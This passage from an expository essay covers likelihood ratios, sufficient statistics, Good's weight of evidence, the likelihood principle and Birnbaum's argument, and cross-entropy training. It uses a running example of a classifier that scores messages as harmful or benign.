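$$\exp\!\Big(\theta\sum x_j-\frac{n\theta^2}{2}\Big)\times\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac12\sum x_j^2\Big).$$

The first factor depends on the scores only through their sum, and the second doesn't involve $\theta$. So the sum is sufficient for every possible mean, including the 0 and 2 of the running example. If the standard deviation is also unknown, one needs the sum of the squares as well.

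### Two simple hypotheses

Write $r(x)$ for the likelihood ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ and $m(x)$ for the average of $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$. Since $p_1=r\,p_0$ and $p_0+p_1=2m$,

$$p_0(x)=\frac{2}{1+r(x)}\,m(x),\qquad p_1(x)=\frac{2\,r(x)}{1+r(x)}\,m(x).$$

This is a factorisation with $T=r$ and $h=m$, so the likelihood ratio is sufficient. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) also bases its proof on the average of the two distributions. Unlike $p_0$, the average also works as the common factor for observations that are impossible under $H_0$, where $r$ is infinite, $p_0=0$ and $p_1=2m$.

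The complete data are also sufficient, of course. The ratio is special because it is *minimal* sufficient, which means that it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. To prove this, let $T$ be any sufficient statistic and divide its two factorisations:

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\frac{g_1(T(x))\,h(x)}{g_0(T(x))\,h(x)}=\frac{g_1(T(x))}{g_0(T(x))}.$$

The value of $T$ therefore determines the ratio. (We can ignore observations with $h(x)=0$, because they have probability zero under both hypotheses.) So a summary that merges observations with different ratios loses information about the choice between $H_0$ and $H_1$. The ratio merges all the observations that can be merged without losing this information.

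The logarithm is one-to-one, so the LLR is minimal sufficient too. Verdú also proves in general that if an operator receives only the number $\ell$, the LLR of some message, then the LLR of that number is $\ell$ itself. This is because every observation with this LLR is $e^\ell$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, so the number $\ell$ is too. In the running example, the LLR is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 and mean 2 for harmful messages or −2 for benign ones, and the log ratio of these two densities at $\ell$ is $\big((\ell+2)^2-(\ell-2)^2\big)/8=\ell$.

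### Sufficiency and optimality

An operator who has already chosen a threshold needs only one bit per message, a flag that shows whether the LLR exceeds the threshold. In the running example, if half of the messages are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the best rule flags scores above 1. The flag is optimal for this operator, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a second operator receives only the flags and can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. This operator's best option is to act on a random 6.3% of the flagged messages, which catches 5.3% of the harmful ones. With the scores themselves, the operator could catch 37% at the same false positive rate.

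One of Verdú's examples makes the same point with a different one-bit output. Adapted to monitoring, the example starts with a monitor that labels each message "harmful", "unclear" or "benign". A harmful message gets "harmful" a third of the time and "unclear" otherwise, while a benign one gets "benign" a third of the time and "unclear" otherwise. Suppose every "unclear" is then replaced with one of the other two labels by a coin toss. If harmful and benign messages are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is one in three before and after the change. But an operator who regards a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss could use the original labels to catch a third of harmful messages with no false alarms. After the change, neither label has a likelihood ratio above 2, so this operator should flag nothing.

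A sufficient statistic doesn't have this limitation. Under the Bayes rule, operators with any prior and any pair of costs can work from the same LLR. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives a more general theorem, which holds for essentially all data that arise in practice. For any decision rule that uses the complete data, there is a rule that uses only the sufficient statistic and has the same expected loss under every hypothesis. As with the die in the four-outcome example, the proof draws a substitute observation from the conditional distribution given $T$, which is known because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and then applies the original rule to the substitute.

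This theorem allows any number of actions, so the LLR is also enough for an operator who can pass a message, send it to a human reviewer or block it. But it requires the loss to depend only on the action and the true hypothesis, not on the topic of the message.

A statistic can also be sufficient but unsuitable for thresholding. Increasing functions of the LLR, such as the posterior probability for a fixed prior, keep both its information and its order, while other one-to-one functions keep only the information. According to lecture notes from MIT, any one-to-one transformation of the data is sufficient, and Verdú proves that relabelling observations this way leaves each observation's LLR unchanged. The relabelling can, however, change the order of the observations.

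Suppose a database codes the monitor's four labels alphabetically, with "high" as 1, "low" as 2, "medium" as 3 and "severe" as 4. An operator who flags codes of 3 and above flags 16% of benign messages and catches 50% of harmful ones. The best rule with the same false positive rate catches 78%. The codes keep all the information in the labels, so a short table that converts each code to its likelihood ratio is enough to recover the best rule. Similarly, the raw score in the earlier example with equal means and different standard deviations was sufficient, because it was the complete observation, but it ranked the messages badly.

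### How much a summary loses

The KL divergence, which is the average LLR in favour of the true hypothesis, lets us measure what an insufficient summary discards. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the distributions of a summary $T$ under the two hypotheses. Because $p_i(x)=q_i(t)\,p_i(x\mid t)$, the LLR splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\log\frac{q_1(t)}{q_0(t)}+\log\frac{p_1(x\mid t)}{p_0(x\mid t)}.$$

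The first part is the evidence in the summary, and the second is the evidence that remains in the data for someone who already knows the summary. Averaging over $p_1$ gives

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)=D(q_1\,\|\,q_0)+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim q_1}\Big[D\big(p_1(\cdot\mid t)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid t)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative, and no summary can have a higher divergence than the data it came from. If $T$ is sufficient, the two conditional distributions are the same, the last term is zero, and the summary preserves the whole divergence. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, proved a general version of this identity, extending earlier results by Kullback and Leibler.

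The next table applies this to the running example. The first column of figures is the average evidence for $H_1$ from a harmful message, and the second is the average evidence for $H_0$ from a benign one.

| What the operator keeps | Harmful message (nats) | Benign message (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The full score | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Which of four bands it is in (cut at 0, 1 and 2) | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Whether it is above 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
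| Whether it is above 2.33 | 1.06 | 0.41 |

Recording only whether a score is above 1 loses 43% of the average evidence. An operator who adds up evidence across an account therefore needs about 16 flags to get as much as nine full scores provide. Four bands keep much more of the evidence than two and need only one more bit. The cut-off at 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%, is nearly as informative as the cut-off at 1 when the account is harmful, but much less informative when it is benign. Most harmful messages score below 2.33, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the account is benign.

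Kullback and Leibler also claimed the converse, that a summary which preserves the divergence must be sufficient. Verdú points out that this holds only if the divergence is finite. Suppose harmful messages sometimes contain a phrase that benign messages never do. The KL divergence of harmful from benign is then infinite. A summary that records only whether the phrase is present also has infinite divergence, but it isn't sufficient if the rest of the message contains evidence when the phrase is absent.

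Discarding data can't improve the ROC curve either. As Verdú notes, any test that uses a summary of the data is also a test that uses the original data, because it computes the summary first.

### A third hypothesis

So far "sufficient" has meant sufficient for choosing between $H_0$ and $H_1$. The example with unequal standard deviations shows why that restriction matters. Benign scores followed $N(0,1)$, harmful scores had the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, and the LLR depended only on $|x|$. An operator who stores only the LLR therefore can't tell a score of +3 from one of −3. Losing the sign doesn't matter for this pair of hypotheses, because under each of them a positive score is as likely as a negative score of the same size.

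Suppose the operator later learns of a second kind of harmful message, $H_2$, with scores from $N(1,1)$. The LLR for $H_2$ against $H_0$ is $x-0.5$. A score of +3 is about 12 times as probable under $H_2$ as under $H_0$, while a score of −3 is only about 1/33 as probable. Someone who knows only that the size is 3 must average over the two signs, which gives a ratio of about 6 in both cases. This ratio understates the evidence for $H_2$ at +3, and it favors $H_2$ at −3, where the signed score favors $H_0$. Averaged over messages of the new kind, losing the sign reduces the evidence for $H_2$ against $H_0$ from 0.5 nats to about 0.16.

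The stored number contains all the evidence relevant to the first comparison but only a third of the evidence relevant to the second. An operator who expects to look for other kinds of misuse later should therefore store more than the LLR for the current kind.

With $k$ simple hypotheses, it is enough to keep $k-1$ ratios, one for each of the other hypotheses against a common reference such as $H_0$. Dividing one by another gives the ratio for any other pair, and the ratios and priors together determine all $k$ posterior probabilities. If some observations are impossible under the reference, the average of all $k$ distributions can serve as the reference instead. This list of ratios is minimal sufficient by the same argument as before, but one of them may determine the others. In the example, $x-0.5$ determines $x$ and therefore the first LLR, so a single number is enough for all three hypotheses,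 though not the one the operator kept.

Adding hypotheses doesn't always require a more detailed summary. Dudley notes that the absolute value of $x$ is sufficient for normal distributions with mean zero, whatever their standard deviation. The sign of $x$ matters only if the hypotheses include a distribution that isn't symmetric about zero.

### Families of hypotheses

Halmos and Savage's 1949 result covers families of any size, provided they are *dominated*, meaning that every distribution has a density with respect to one common measure. Families of ordinary probability densities qualify, as do families of distributions on a fixed list of discrete outcomes. In such a family, a statistic is sufficient exactly when the likelihood ratio of every pair of distributions depends on the data only through that statistic. A statistic that is sufficient for each pair is therefore sufficient for the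 whole family.

In an undominated family, a statistic that is sufficient for every pair of distributions may not be sufficient for the whole family. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives the example of the family of all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 that put all their probability on a countable set of points. Suppose a statistician can ask only whether $x$ belongs to particular countable sets. For any two of these distributions, such questions are enough to identify $x$, because the pair allows only countably many values. But no single rule based on such questions can determine whether $x$ is at most 1/2 for every distribution in the family. Verdú considers undominated families the exception in most applications. Two hypotheses always form a dominated family, since the average of the two distributions can serve as the common measure.

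*Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) identifies a different problem with large families, showing that a quick test for minimal sufficiency given in many textbooks is not valid in general. A statistic $T$ passes the test if, for any two observations $x$ and $y$, the ratio $p_\theta(y)/p_\theta(x)$ is the same for every value of the parameter $\theta$ exactly when $T(x)=T(y)$.

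Their counterexample uses two or more independent observations from $N(\theta,1)$, for which the sum is sufficient. For each $\theta$, they set the joint density to zero at one point of the sample space, which doesn't change any probability. They choose these points so that every possible sample is the altered point for some $\theta$. For any two different samples $x$ and $y$, the density is therefore zero at $y$ but not at $x$ for some $\theta$, so the ratio can't be the same for every $\theta$. The test wrongly implies that only the complete sample is minimal sufficient, when the sum is a smaller sufficient statistic.

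This trick needs uncountably many hypotheses. With two hypotheses, or any countable number, the altered points together have probability zero, so one can discard them all at once. Cavalcante and Patriota's corrected methods rely on this by comparing densities over a countable part of the family. Their counterexample therefore doesn't affect the minimality of the ratio for two simple hypotheses.

Cavalcante and Patriota also refute a criterion by Johann Pfanzagl, and this one fails even with two hypotheses. It uses the factors $g_i$ from the factorisation theorem. By this criterion, $T$ is minimal sufficient if different values of $T$ always have different factors under at least one hypothesis. The counterexample has four outcomes, with probabilities $\theta/3$, $2\theta/3$, $(1-\theta)/3$ and $2(1-\theta)/3$. Take $\theta=1/4$ as $H_0$ and $\theta=3/4$ as $H_1$. The first two outcomes have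 probabilities 1/12 and 2/12 under $H_0$, and 3/12 and 6/12 under $H_1$. If $T$ is the complete observation and $h=1$, the factors are these probabilities. They differ for every pair of outcomes, so the complete observation would be minimal by Pfanzagl's criterion. But the first two outcomes both have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the last two both have a ratio of 1/3, so a statistic with only two values is sufficient. The criterion fails because it compares the factors themselves, which can differ by a constant multiple that is the same under both hypotheses and so cancels in the likelihood ratio.

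## The ratio as a measure of evidence

The Neyman–Pearson lemma and the Bayes rule are both about choosing an action. A scientist reporting an experiment, or an expert witness at a trial, often has no action to choose and only wants to state how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. The likelihood ratio is sufficient for choosing between two simple hypotheses, but it doesn't follow that it is the right measure of the strength of evidence, or that a ratio of 20 is equally strong evidence in every experiment.

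### Weight of evidence

Good's *Weight of Evidence* derives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from a few requirements. The weight of evidence for a hypothesis should depend only on how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In a trial, these are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence, and Good couldn't see what else could matter. The weight and the prior probability together should determine the posterior probability. These requirements imply that the weight is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If weights should also add up, like weights in a pair of scales, the function must be a logarithm, and only the unit remains to be chosen.

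Some philosophers have instead measured support by how much the observation raises the probability of the hypothesis. Good objected that a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 would then count as much as a rise from 3/4 to 1. The first rise requires a likelihood ratio of 3, while the second requires proof of the hypothesis.

One nat is 4.34 of Turing's decibans. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, the deciban is named after Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets on which British codebreakers entered their scores. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive directly. Ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans, which makes mental arithmetic easy.

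Suppose a die is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die, so each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result has probability 2/3 from the loaded die and 5/6 from the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts about 1 deciban. Ten sixes in 20 throws therefore give about $10\times 3-10\times 1=20$ decibans, or a ratio of about 100 (110 without rounding). A fair die produces ten or more sixes in about one in 1,670 sets of 20 throws, so taking 1,670 as the strength of the evidence would overstate it about 15-fold.

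Others used this quantity before Turing. The philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878, though Good thinks Peirce made a mistake in defining it. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the odds formula in 1921. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* calls the claim that he did "flat-out wrong".

John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" differently. As the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld recalled in a comment printed with Good's survey, Keynes's weight of evidence grows with every relevant observation, whichever side it favours. Good's weight is the difference between the evidence on the two sides, while Keynes's is closer to the sum. Ten sixes in 41 throws leave Good's weight at almost exactly zero, the same as no throws, so the ratio doesn't distinguish plentiful but balanced evidence from no evidence.

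### The law of likelihood

Good was a Bayesian and used the ratio to update prior odds to posterior odds. *Likelihoodists* use the ratio without a prior. Their central claim, the law of likelihood, is that an observation $x$ favours $H_1$ over $H_0$ exactly when $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ exceeds one, and that the ratio measures by how much. According to *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (Lew, 2015), the philosopher Ian Hacking first specified the law in 1965. A. W. F. Edwards defended a likelihood-based theory of inference in his 1972 book *Likelihood*, as did the statistician Richard Royall in *Statistical Evidence* (1997).

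The law of likelihood only compares hypotheses, so it never makes an observation evidence for $H_1$ without reference to a rival hypothesis. An observation that favours $H_1$ over $H_0$ may also favour some $H_2$ over both. Not all Bayesian measures of support are consistent with the law, and Festa and Cevolani define one that violates even a weakened version of it.

One argument for trusting large ratios comes from a theorem of Turing's. If $H_0$ is true, the expected value of the likelihood ratio is

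$$\int p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx=\int p_1(x)\,dx=1.$$

When $H_0$ is true, the likelihood ratio of $H_1$ to $H_0$ averages one, or less than one if some observations are possible only under $H_1$. For example, if a single throw of a fair die gives a ratio of 2 for one face and $\tfrac45$ for each of the other five, the average is $\tfrac16\times 2+\tfrac56\times\tfrac45=1$. Since the ratio is never negative, it reaches $k$ or more with probability at most $1/k$, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above one. So a false hypothesis specified before anyone sees the data has at most a 1 in 100 chance of gaining a factor of 100 or more over the truth.

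### The trick deck

You shuffle an ordinary-looking deck of cards, and the top card is the ace of diamonds. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that the deck is normal and $H_1$ the hypothesis that all 52 cards are the ace of diamonds. The draw has probability 1/52 under $H_0$ and 1 under $H_1$, so the likelihood ratio is 52, or 17 decibans. By the law of likelihood, this is strong evidence for $H_1$ over $H_0$. Yet hardly anyone would now believe $H_1$. Drawing the seven of clubs would have been equally strong evidence for a deck full of sevens of clubs over a normal one.

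Likelihoodists reply that the ratio measures only evidence. Royall distinguished how to interpret an observation as evidence from what to believe and what to do. If a dealer had picked one of these two decks by tossing a coin, 52 to 1 would be the right odds after the draw. The conclusion seems absurd because we knew before the draw that such decks are rare.

Bayesians put this knowledge into the prior. Suppose that 1% of decks are trick decks, divided equally among the 52 possible cards. Drawing the ace of diamonds raises the probability that the deck contains only that card from 1 in 5,200 to 1%. But it also rules out the other 51 kinds, so the total probability of a trick deck is still 1%. "Some trick deck" is a composite hypothesis, and with equal weights it gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, the same as a normal deck does, so the ratio between the two is 1. If you put the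 card back, shuffle and draw the ace of diamonds again, the ratio for both draws together rises to 52 and the probability of a trick deck to 34%.

These replies are compatible, but only the Bayesian one addresses whether the deck is a trick deck at all, which is what most people who look at the card want to know. Without weights on the 52 kinds of trick deck, a likelihoodist has no single ratio for that question. The example also shows why the $1/k$ bound requires a hypothesis chosen in advance. If the deck is normal, the all-aces-of-diamonds hypothesis gets a ratio of 52 with probability 1/52, but whichever trick deck matches the drawn card always gets a ratio of 52.

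Hacking himself lost confidence in the law partly because of a similar counterexample, in which a rival hypothesis assigns probability 1 to whatever happened. In a 1972 review of Edwards's book, he wrote, "I cannot take the actual log-likelihood number as an objective measure of anything". Lew argues that likelihood-based inference doesn't have to admit such hypotheses.

### Birnbaum's argument

The law of likelihood compares hypotheses given one observation, whereas the *likelihood principle* compares observations, which may come from different experiments. Under the principle, two outcomes $x$ and $y$ are equivalent as evidence about $\theta$ if their probabilities are proportional across all the hypotheses considered, so that $p_\theta(x)=c\,q_\theta(y)$ for every such $\theta$, with the same constant $c$. Gandenberger (2015), in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, calls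 the law a "near-corollary" of the principle.

For example, one experimenter tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads. Another tosses until the third tail, which comes on the twelfth toss, and so also gets nine heads. If the probability of heads is $\theta$, these outcomes have probabilities $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$. The constants cancel in any likelihood ratio, and both outcomes favour $\theta=3/4$ over $\theta=1/2$ by a factor of 4.8. Their *p-values* differ, however. A p-value is the probability, if $H_0$ is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a fair coin it is 7.3% in the 12-toss experiment and 3.3% in the third-tail experiment, because the two experiments have different possible results more extreme than the one observed.

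In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that, as Steel notes, were far less controversial than the principle itself. The *sufficiency principle* is that two outcomes of the same experiment are equivalent as evidence if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both. The *conditionality principle* is that if an irrelevant random device chooses which of two experiments to perform, the outcome is the same evidence as if the experimenter had planned the chosen experiment from the start.

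Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* illustrates conditionality with thermometers. You and a colleague both want the laboratory's good thermometer, so you toss a coin for it and win. Someone down the hall owns an identical thermometer and gets the same reading from an identical sample. It would be odd if your reading were weaker evidence than theirs just because you might have had to use a worse thermometer.

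Yet the most powerful test depends on the worse thermometer even when the coin selects the better one. Suppose the temperature is either 0° or 3°, and the thermometers have standard errors of 1° and 3°. A tester who allows 5% false positives with each has an average recall of 58.6%. The best test with a 5% rate over the whole procedure, including the coin toss, allows about 3.3% with the good thermometer and 6.7% with the bad one, and its recall is 59.3%. A tester who switched to it would be stricter with the good thermometer only because the coin might have landed the other way. The best test uses the same LLR threshold, 1.0, for both thermometers. The coin toss affects the choice of threshold but not the LLR of a given reading.

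The proof combines the sufficiency and conditionality principles. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to run the 12-toss experiment or the third-tail experiment. If the result is nine heads and three tails, it came from the 12-toss experiment with probability 220/275, or 80%, whatever $\theta$ is. A statistic that records everything except which experiment produced this result is therefore sufficient, so by the sufficiency principle the two outcomes are equivalent evidence within the mixed experiment. By the conditionality principle, each outcome is also equivalent to the same outcome in an experiment run on its own. Nine heads in 12 tosses is therefore equivalent evidence to nine heads before the third tail. The same argument shows that any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods are equivalent evidence, which is the likelihood principle.

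### Is the proof sound?

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that Birnbaum's argument either contradicts itself or assumes what it sets out to prove. She reads its premises as instructions for calculating an inference. On this reading, merging the two outcomes in the mixed experiment means averaging over the experiments, which gives a p-value of 5.3%. Conditionality rules out the average and requires 7.3% or 3.3%, depending on the experiment performed, so one can't follow both instructions.

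Gandenberger replies that Birnbaum's premises are only claims that certain outcomes are equivalent, not instructions, and one can make any number of such claims without contradiction. The premises conflict only for someone who must choose a sampling distribution, and whether sampling distributions matter to evidence is what's in dispute. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, make a similar diagnosis, and Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, accuses Mayo of attacking a "straw man".

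The reply seems right about the logic. A statistician who reports 7.3% for one outcome and 3.3% for the other treats them as different evidence although they share a sufficient statistic, and so rejects Birnbaum's sufficiency principle as he stated it. But Mayo's argument does give frequentists a reason to reject it in that form. Birnbaum himself later blamed an "unqualified equivalence formulation" of conditionality for "the monster of the likelihood axiom" and, according to Mayo, came to accept the likelihood principle only for simple hypotheses specified in advance.

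Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, raises a different objection. A relation can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. Two students may each have shared a professor with a third but not with each other. Evans argues that Birnbaum's premises supply only the direct links, and that accepting them doesn't commit anyone to the chain. In his example, an observation consists of two digits:

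| Observation | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability under B | 1/12 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

The first digit is 1 with probability 1/3 under both hypotheses, and the second is 1 with probability 1/2 under both. A strong form of conditionality therefore lets us treat either digit as the result of an irrelevant random device. Suppose we observe (1,1) and guess whichever hypothesis has the higher likelihood. If we treat the first digit as fixed, this method is right 1/2 of the time under A and 3/4 of the time under B. If we treat the second as fixed, it is right 1/3 of the time under A and 5/6 of the time under B. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of A in both cases, and this form of conditionality makes them equivalent, but Evans doubts that frequentists would call them the same evidence.

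Peña and Berger answer that "same evidence" has to be transitive, so if $x$ warrants the same conclusion as $y$, and $y$ the same conclusion as $z$, then $x$ warrants the same conclusion as $z$. They add that Birnbaum's proof needs conditionality only for real random choices between experiments, and neither digit in Evans's example is such a choice. It is hard to see what evidential equivalence could mean if it weren't transitive, but the dispute continues, and *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) still presents Evans's result as the resolution.

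Other critics accept the logic but restrict the premises. John Kalbfleisch, for example, proposed applying sufficiency only to experiments that involve no random choice between component experiments. Gandenberger's proof avoids this restriction by replacing the sufficiency principle with a new premise. Under this premise, if two regions of a spinner are each known to cover half its area, a single spin gives the same evidence as tossing a coin to select a region and then spinning within it. Together with a broader form of conditionality, this premise is enough to derive the likelihood principle.

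Bayesians don't need either proof. Evans (2014) points out in his *Discussion* of Mayo's paper that Bayesians get a form of the principle from conditional probability, since the data affect the posterior only through the likelihoods. Frequentists can also accept the principle and keep their methods. Gandenberger notes that the principle rules those methods out only if a method must track evidence, whereas Neyman and Pearson wanted rules of behaviour with low error rates.

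### Optional stopping

The most disputed consequence of the likelihood principle arises when an experimenter decides when to stop by looking at the data. In Mayo's example, measurements are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, taken here as 1, and $H_0$ is that their mean is zero. The experimenter keeps measuring until the sample average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level, which first happens after 169 measurements. A second experimenter planned 169 measurements from the start and got the same average, 0.151.

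The likelihood ratio is the same for both. At each step, the measurements so far determine whether the experimenter stops, whatever the true mean is. The stopping rule therefore contributes the same factor to the likelihood of every hypothesis, which cancels in the ratio.

Error-rate theorists see this as a reason to reject the principle. An experimenter who uses this stopping rule will eventually reach 1.96 standard errors with probability 1, even if the mean is zero. Mayo holds that a result is poor evidence against $H_0$ if the procedure would readily have produced it even if $H_0$ were true, and she quotes the statistician David Cox's view that the example "is enough to refute the strong likelihood principle". *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger, Wolpert and colleagues, 1988) instead faults the p-value, because it depends on outcomes that didn't occur.

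If the rival hypothesis is simple and specified in advance, the $1/k$ bound still holds however the experimenter decides when to stop, but it fails if the rival is whichever mean fits best. When the average is $z$ standard errors from zero, the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting mean to zero is $e^{z^2/2}$, which is 6.8 at 1.96 standard errors and 90 at 3. An experimenter who keeps measuring will eventually reach 3 standard errors even if the true mean is zero, so a false hypothesis is certain to gain a factor of 90 over the true one. As with the trick deck, the rival is chosen to fit the data. The damage is limited, though, because the favoured mean after $n$ measurements is only $3/\sqrt n$, which is closer to zero the longer the experimenter has to wait.

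Bayesians who fix a prior over the possible means beforehand avoid the problem, because averaging over the prior turns the composite rival into a single distribution, and the bound applies to it. The stopping rule can still matter in some "objective" Bayesian methods, where the prior is chosen to suit the experiment and can change with the stopping rule.

### Three readings of the same data

The 169 measurements show how much the interpretations can differ. The Bayes factor in the table uses a $N(0,1)$ prior for the mean under $H_1$.

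| Reading | Result | Needed besides the data | Depends on the stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | p-value of 5% if the sample size was fixed | The sampling plan | Yes |
| Likelihoodist evidence | 6.8 to 1 for a mean of 0.15 over zero; 4,400 to 1 for zero over a mean of 0.5 | A specific rival | No |
| Bayes factor | 1.9 to 1 for zero | A prior over the rivals | No, if the prior is fixed |

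A tester with a fixed sample size and a 5% level would reject zero. A likelihoodist would not judge zero until someone specified an alternative hypothesis. A Bayesian with this prior would lean slightly towards zero, and one with a prior concentrated near 0.15 would lean away from it.

With more data, the disagreement can become extreme. Good imagines an urn with 100 black and white balls, from which you draw one ball at a time with replacement. $H_0$ is that 50 of the balls are black. Suppose the number of black draws is two standard deviations above half, which gives a two-sided p-value of 4.55%. After 2,500 draws, this means 52% of the draws were black, and the data favour 52 black balls over 50 by about 7 to 1. After 90,000 draws, it means only 50.3% were black, and the data favour 50 black balls over every other possible number by at least 400 to 1. A test at the 5% level rejects $H_0$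 in both cases. After 90,000 draws, however, the likelihoodist regards the result as strong evidence for $H_0$ against each rival, and so does the Bayesian, whatever the prior weights on the rivals.

Pawitan (2021) describes how frequentists, Bayesians and likelihoodists reach substantially different figures for the strength of the same DNA evidence in court.

When both hypotheses are simple and specified in advance, all three readings start from the same ratio and differ only in how it is used. If the die gives a ratio of 100 after 20 throws, the Bayesian needs prior odds before concluding that it is loaded, while the likelihoodist can just report the 100. The tester must also know whether the plan was to throw it 20 times.

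## How cross-entropy training recovers the ratio

So far we have assumed that both distributions are known. For text they never are, since nobody can write down the probability that a benign or harmful user would produce a particular conversation. Developers usually have only example conversations from each kind of user, but they can learn the LLR from these without modelling either distribution. The most common way of training a classifier, minimizing cross-entropy, does this.

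### The logit identity

A classifier takes an observation $x$ and outputs a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its *cross-entropy loss* on a labelled example is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true label, which is $-\log f(x)$ for a harmful example and $-\log(1-f(x))$ for a benign one. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss. Suppose for now that training data is unlimited and the classifier can represent any function. We can then choose the best output for each $x$ separately.

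Let $\eta$ be the probability that a training example with observation $x$ is harmful. The expected loss at $x$ is

$$-\eta\log f-(1-\eta)\log(1-f).$$

Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-\eta/f+(1-\eta)/(1-f)$, which is zero when $f=\eta$. The expression is convex in $f$, so this is the minimum. The best output is therefore $P(H_1\mid x)$, with the mix of classes in the training set as the prior. Taking log odds and applying Bayes' rule gives

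$$\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=\text{LLR}(x)+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of harmful and benign examples in the training set. The left side is the *logit*. In most neural classifiers it is the number the last layer computes, before a final step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the two classes are equally common in training, the logit is the LLR. If 10% of the examples are harmful, the logit is the LLR minus 2.2.

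In the running example, benign scores come from $N(0,1)$ and harmful ones from $N(2,1)$, so the LLR is $2x-2$. Logistic regression fits a logit of the form $ax+b$, and a large balanced sample would give $a=2$ and $b=-2$. With 10% harmful examples, the slope would be the same and the intercept would be $-4.2$.

### What the excess loss measures

If the output at $x$ is $f$ instead of $\eta$, the expected loss there exceeds the minimum by

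$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{f}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-f}.$$

This is the KL divergence of the true label probabilities from the predicted ones. The classifier's excess loss is the average of this divergence over $x$, so it is zero only if the output equals the true probability almost everywhere. The minimum loss is above zero because the same $x$ can come from either class. In the balanced running example it is 0.36 nats, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always outputs 1/2.

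*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the total loss into three parts. The first is miscalibration, the average KL divergence between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies among examples with the same output. The second is the information about the label that $x$ contains and the output doesn't, which is zero exactly when the output is a sufficient statistic. The third is the uncertainty about the label that remains even when $x$ is known. In one example, two equally common kinds of input belong to the positive class with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A classifier that outputs 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs are positive, but it loses 0.37 nats of information by giving both kinds the same output.

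The formula for the excess loss also shows that training does little to correct errors when the true LLR is far from zero. Suppose the classes are balanced and the classifier's logit is off by 2. If it outputs 2 where the true LLR is 0, the excess loss is 0.43 nats. If it outputs 7 where the true LLR is 9, the excess loss is about 0.0005 nats, roughly 800 times smaller. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the Bayes threshold is an LLR of 9.2. An operator looking for rare events therefore makes decisions in a region where errors in the LLR barely change the cross-entropy loss.

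### Which losses identify the ratio

A loss is *proper* if the true probability minimises its expected value, and *strictly proper* if nothing else does. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, construct proper losses from decision theory. They start with any decision that has known costs, make the Bayes decision as if the classifier's output were the true probability, and use the resulting cost as the loss. The true probability leads to the best decision on average, so no other output can have a lower expected loss. With a single yes-or-no decision, however, every output on the same side of the threshold has the same loss. A strictly proper loss has to combine decisions with many different cost ratios, as cross-entropy and squared error do.

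Some losses apply to outputs that aren't probabilities. In the table, $f$ is restricted to the range the loss requires, while $g$ can be any real number. The last column assumes balanced classes.

| Loss | On a harmful example | On a benign example | Best output | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log f$ | $-\log(1-f)$ | $P(H_1\mid x)$ | $f/(1-f)$ |
| Squared error | $(1-f)^2$ | $f^2$ | $P(H_1\mid x)$ | $f/(1-f)$ |
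| Maximum likelihood classifier | $-\log f$ | $f-1$ | the ratio itself | $f$ |
| Square root | $1/\sqrt f$ | $\sqrt f$ | the ratio itself | $f$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-g}$ | $e^{g}$ | half the LLR | $e^{2g}$ |
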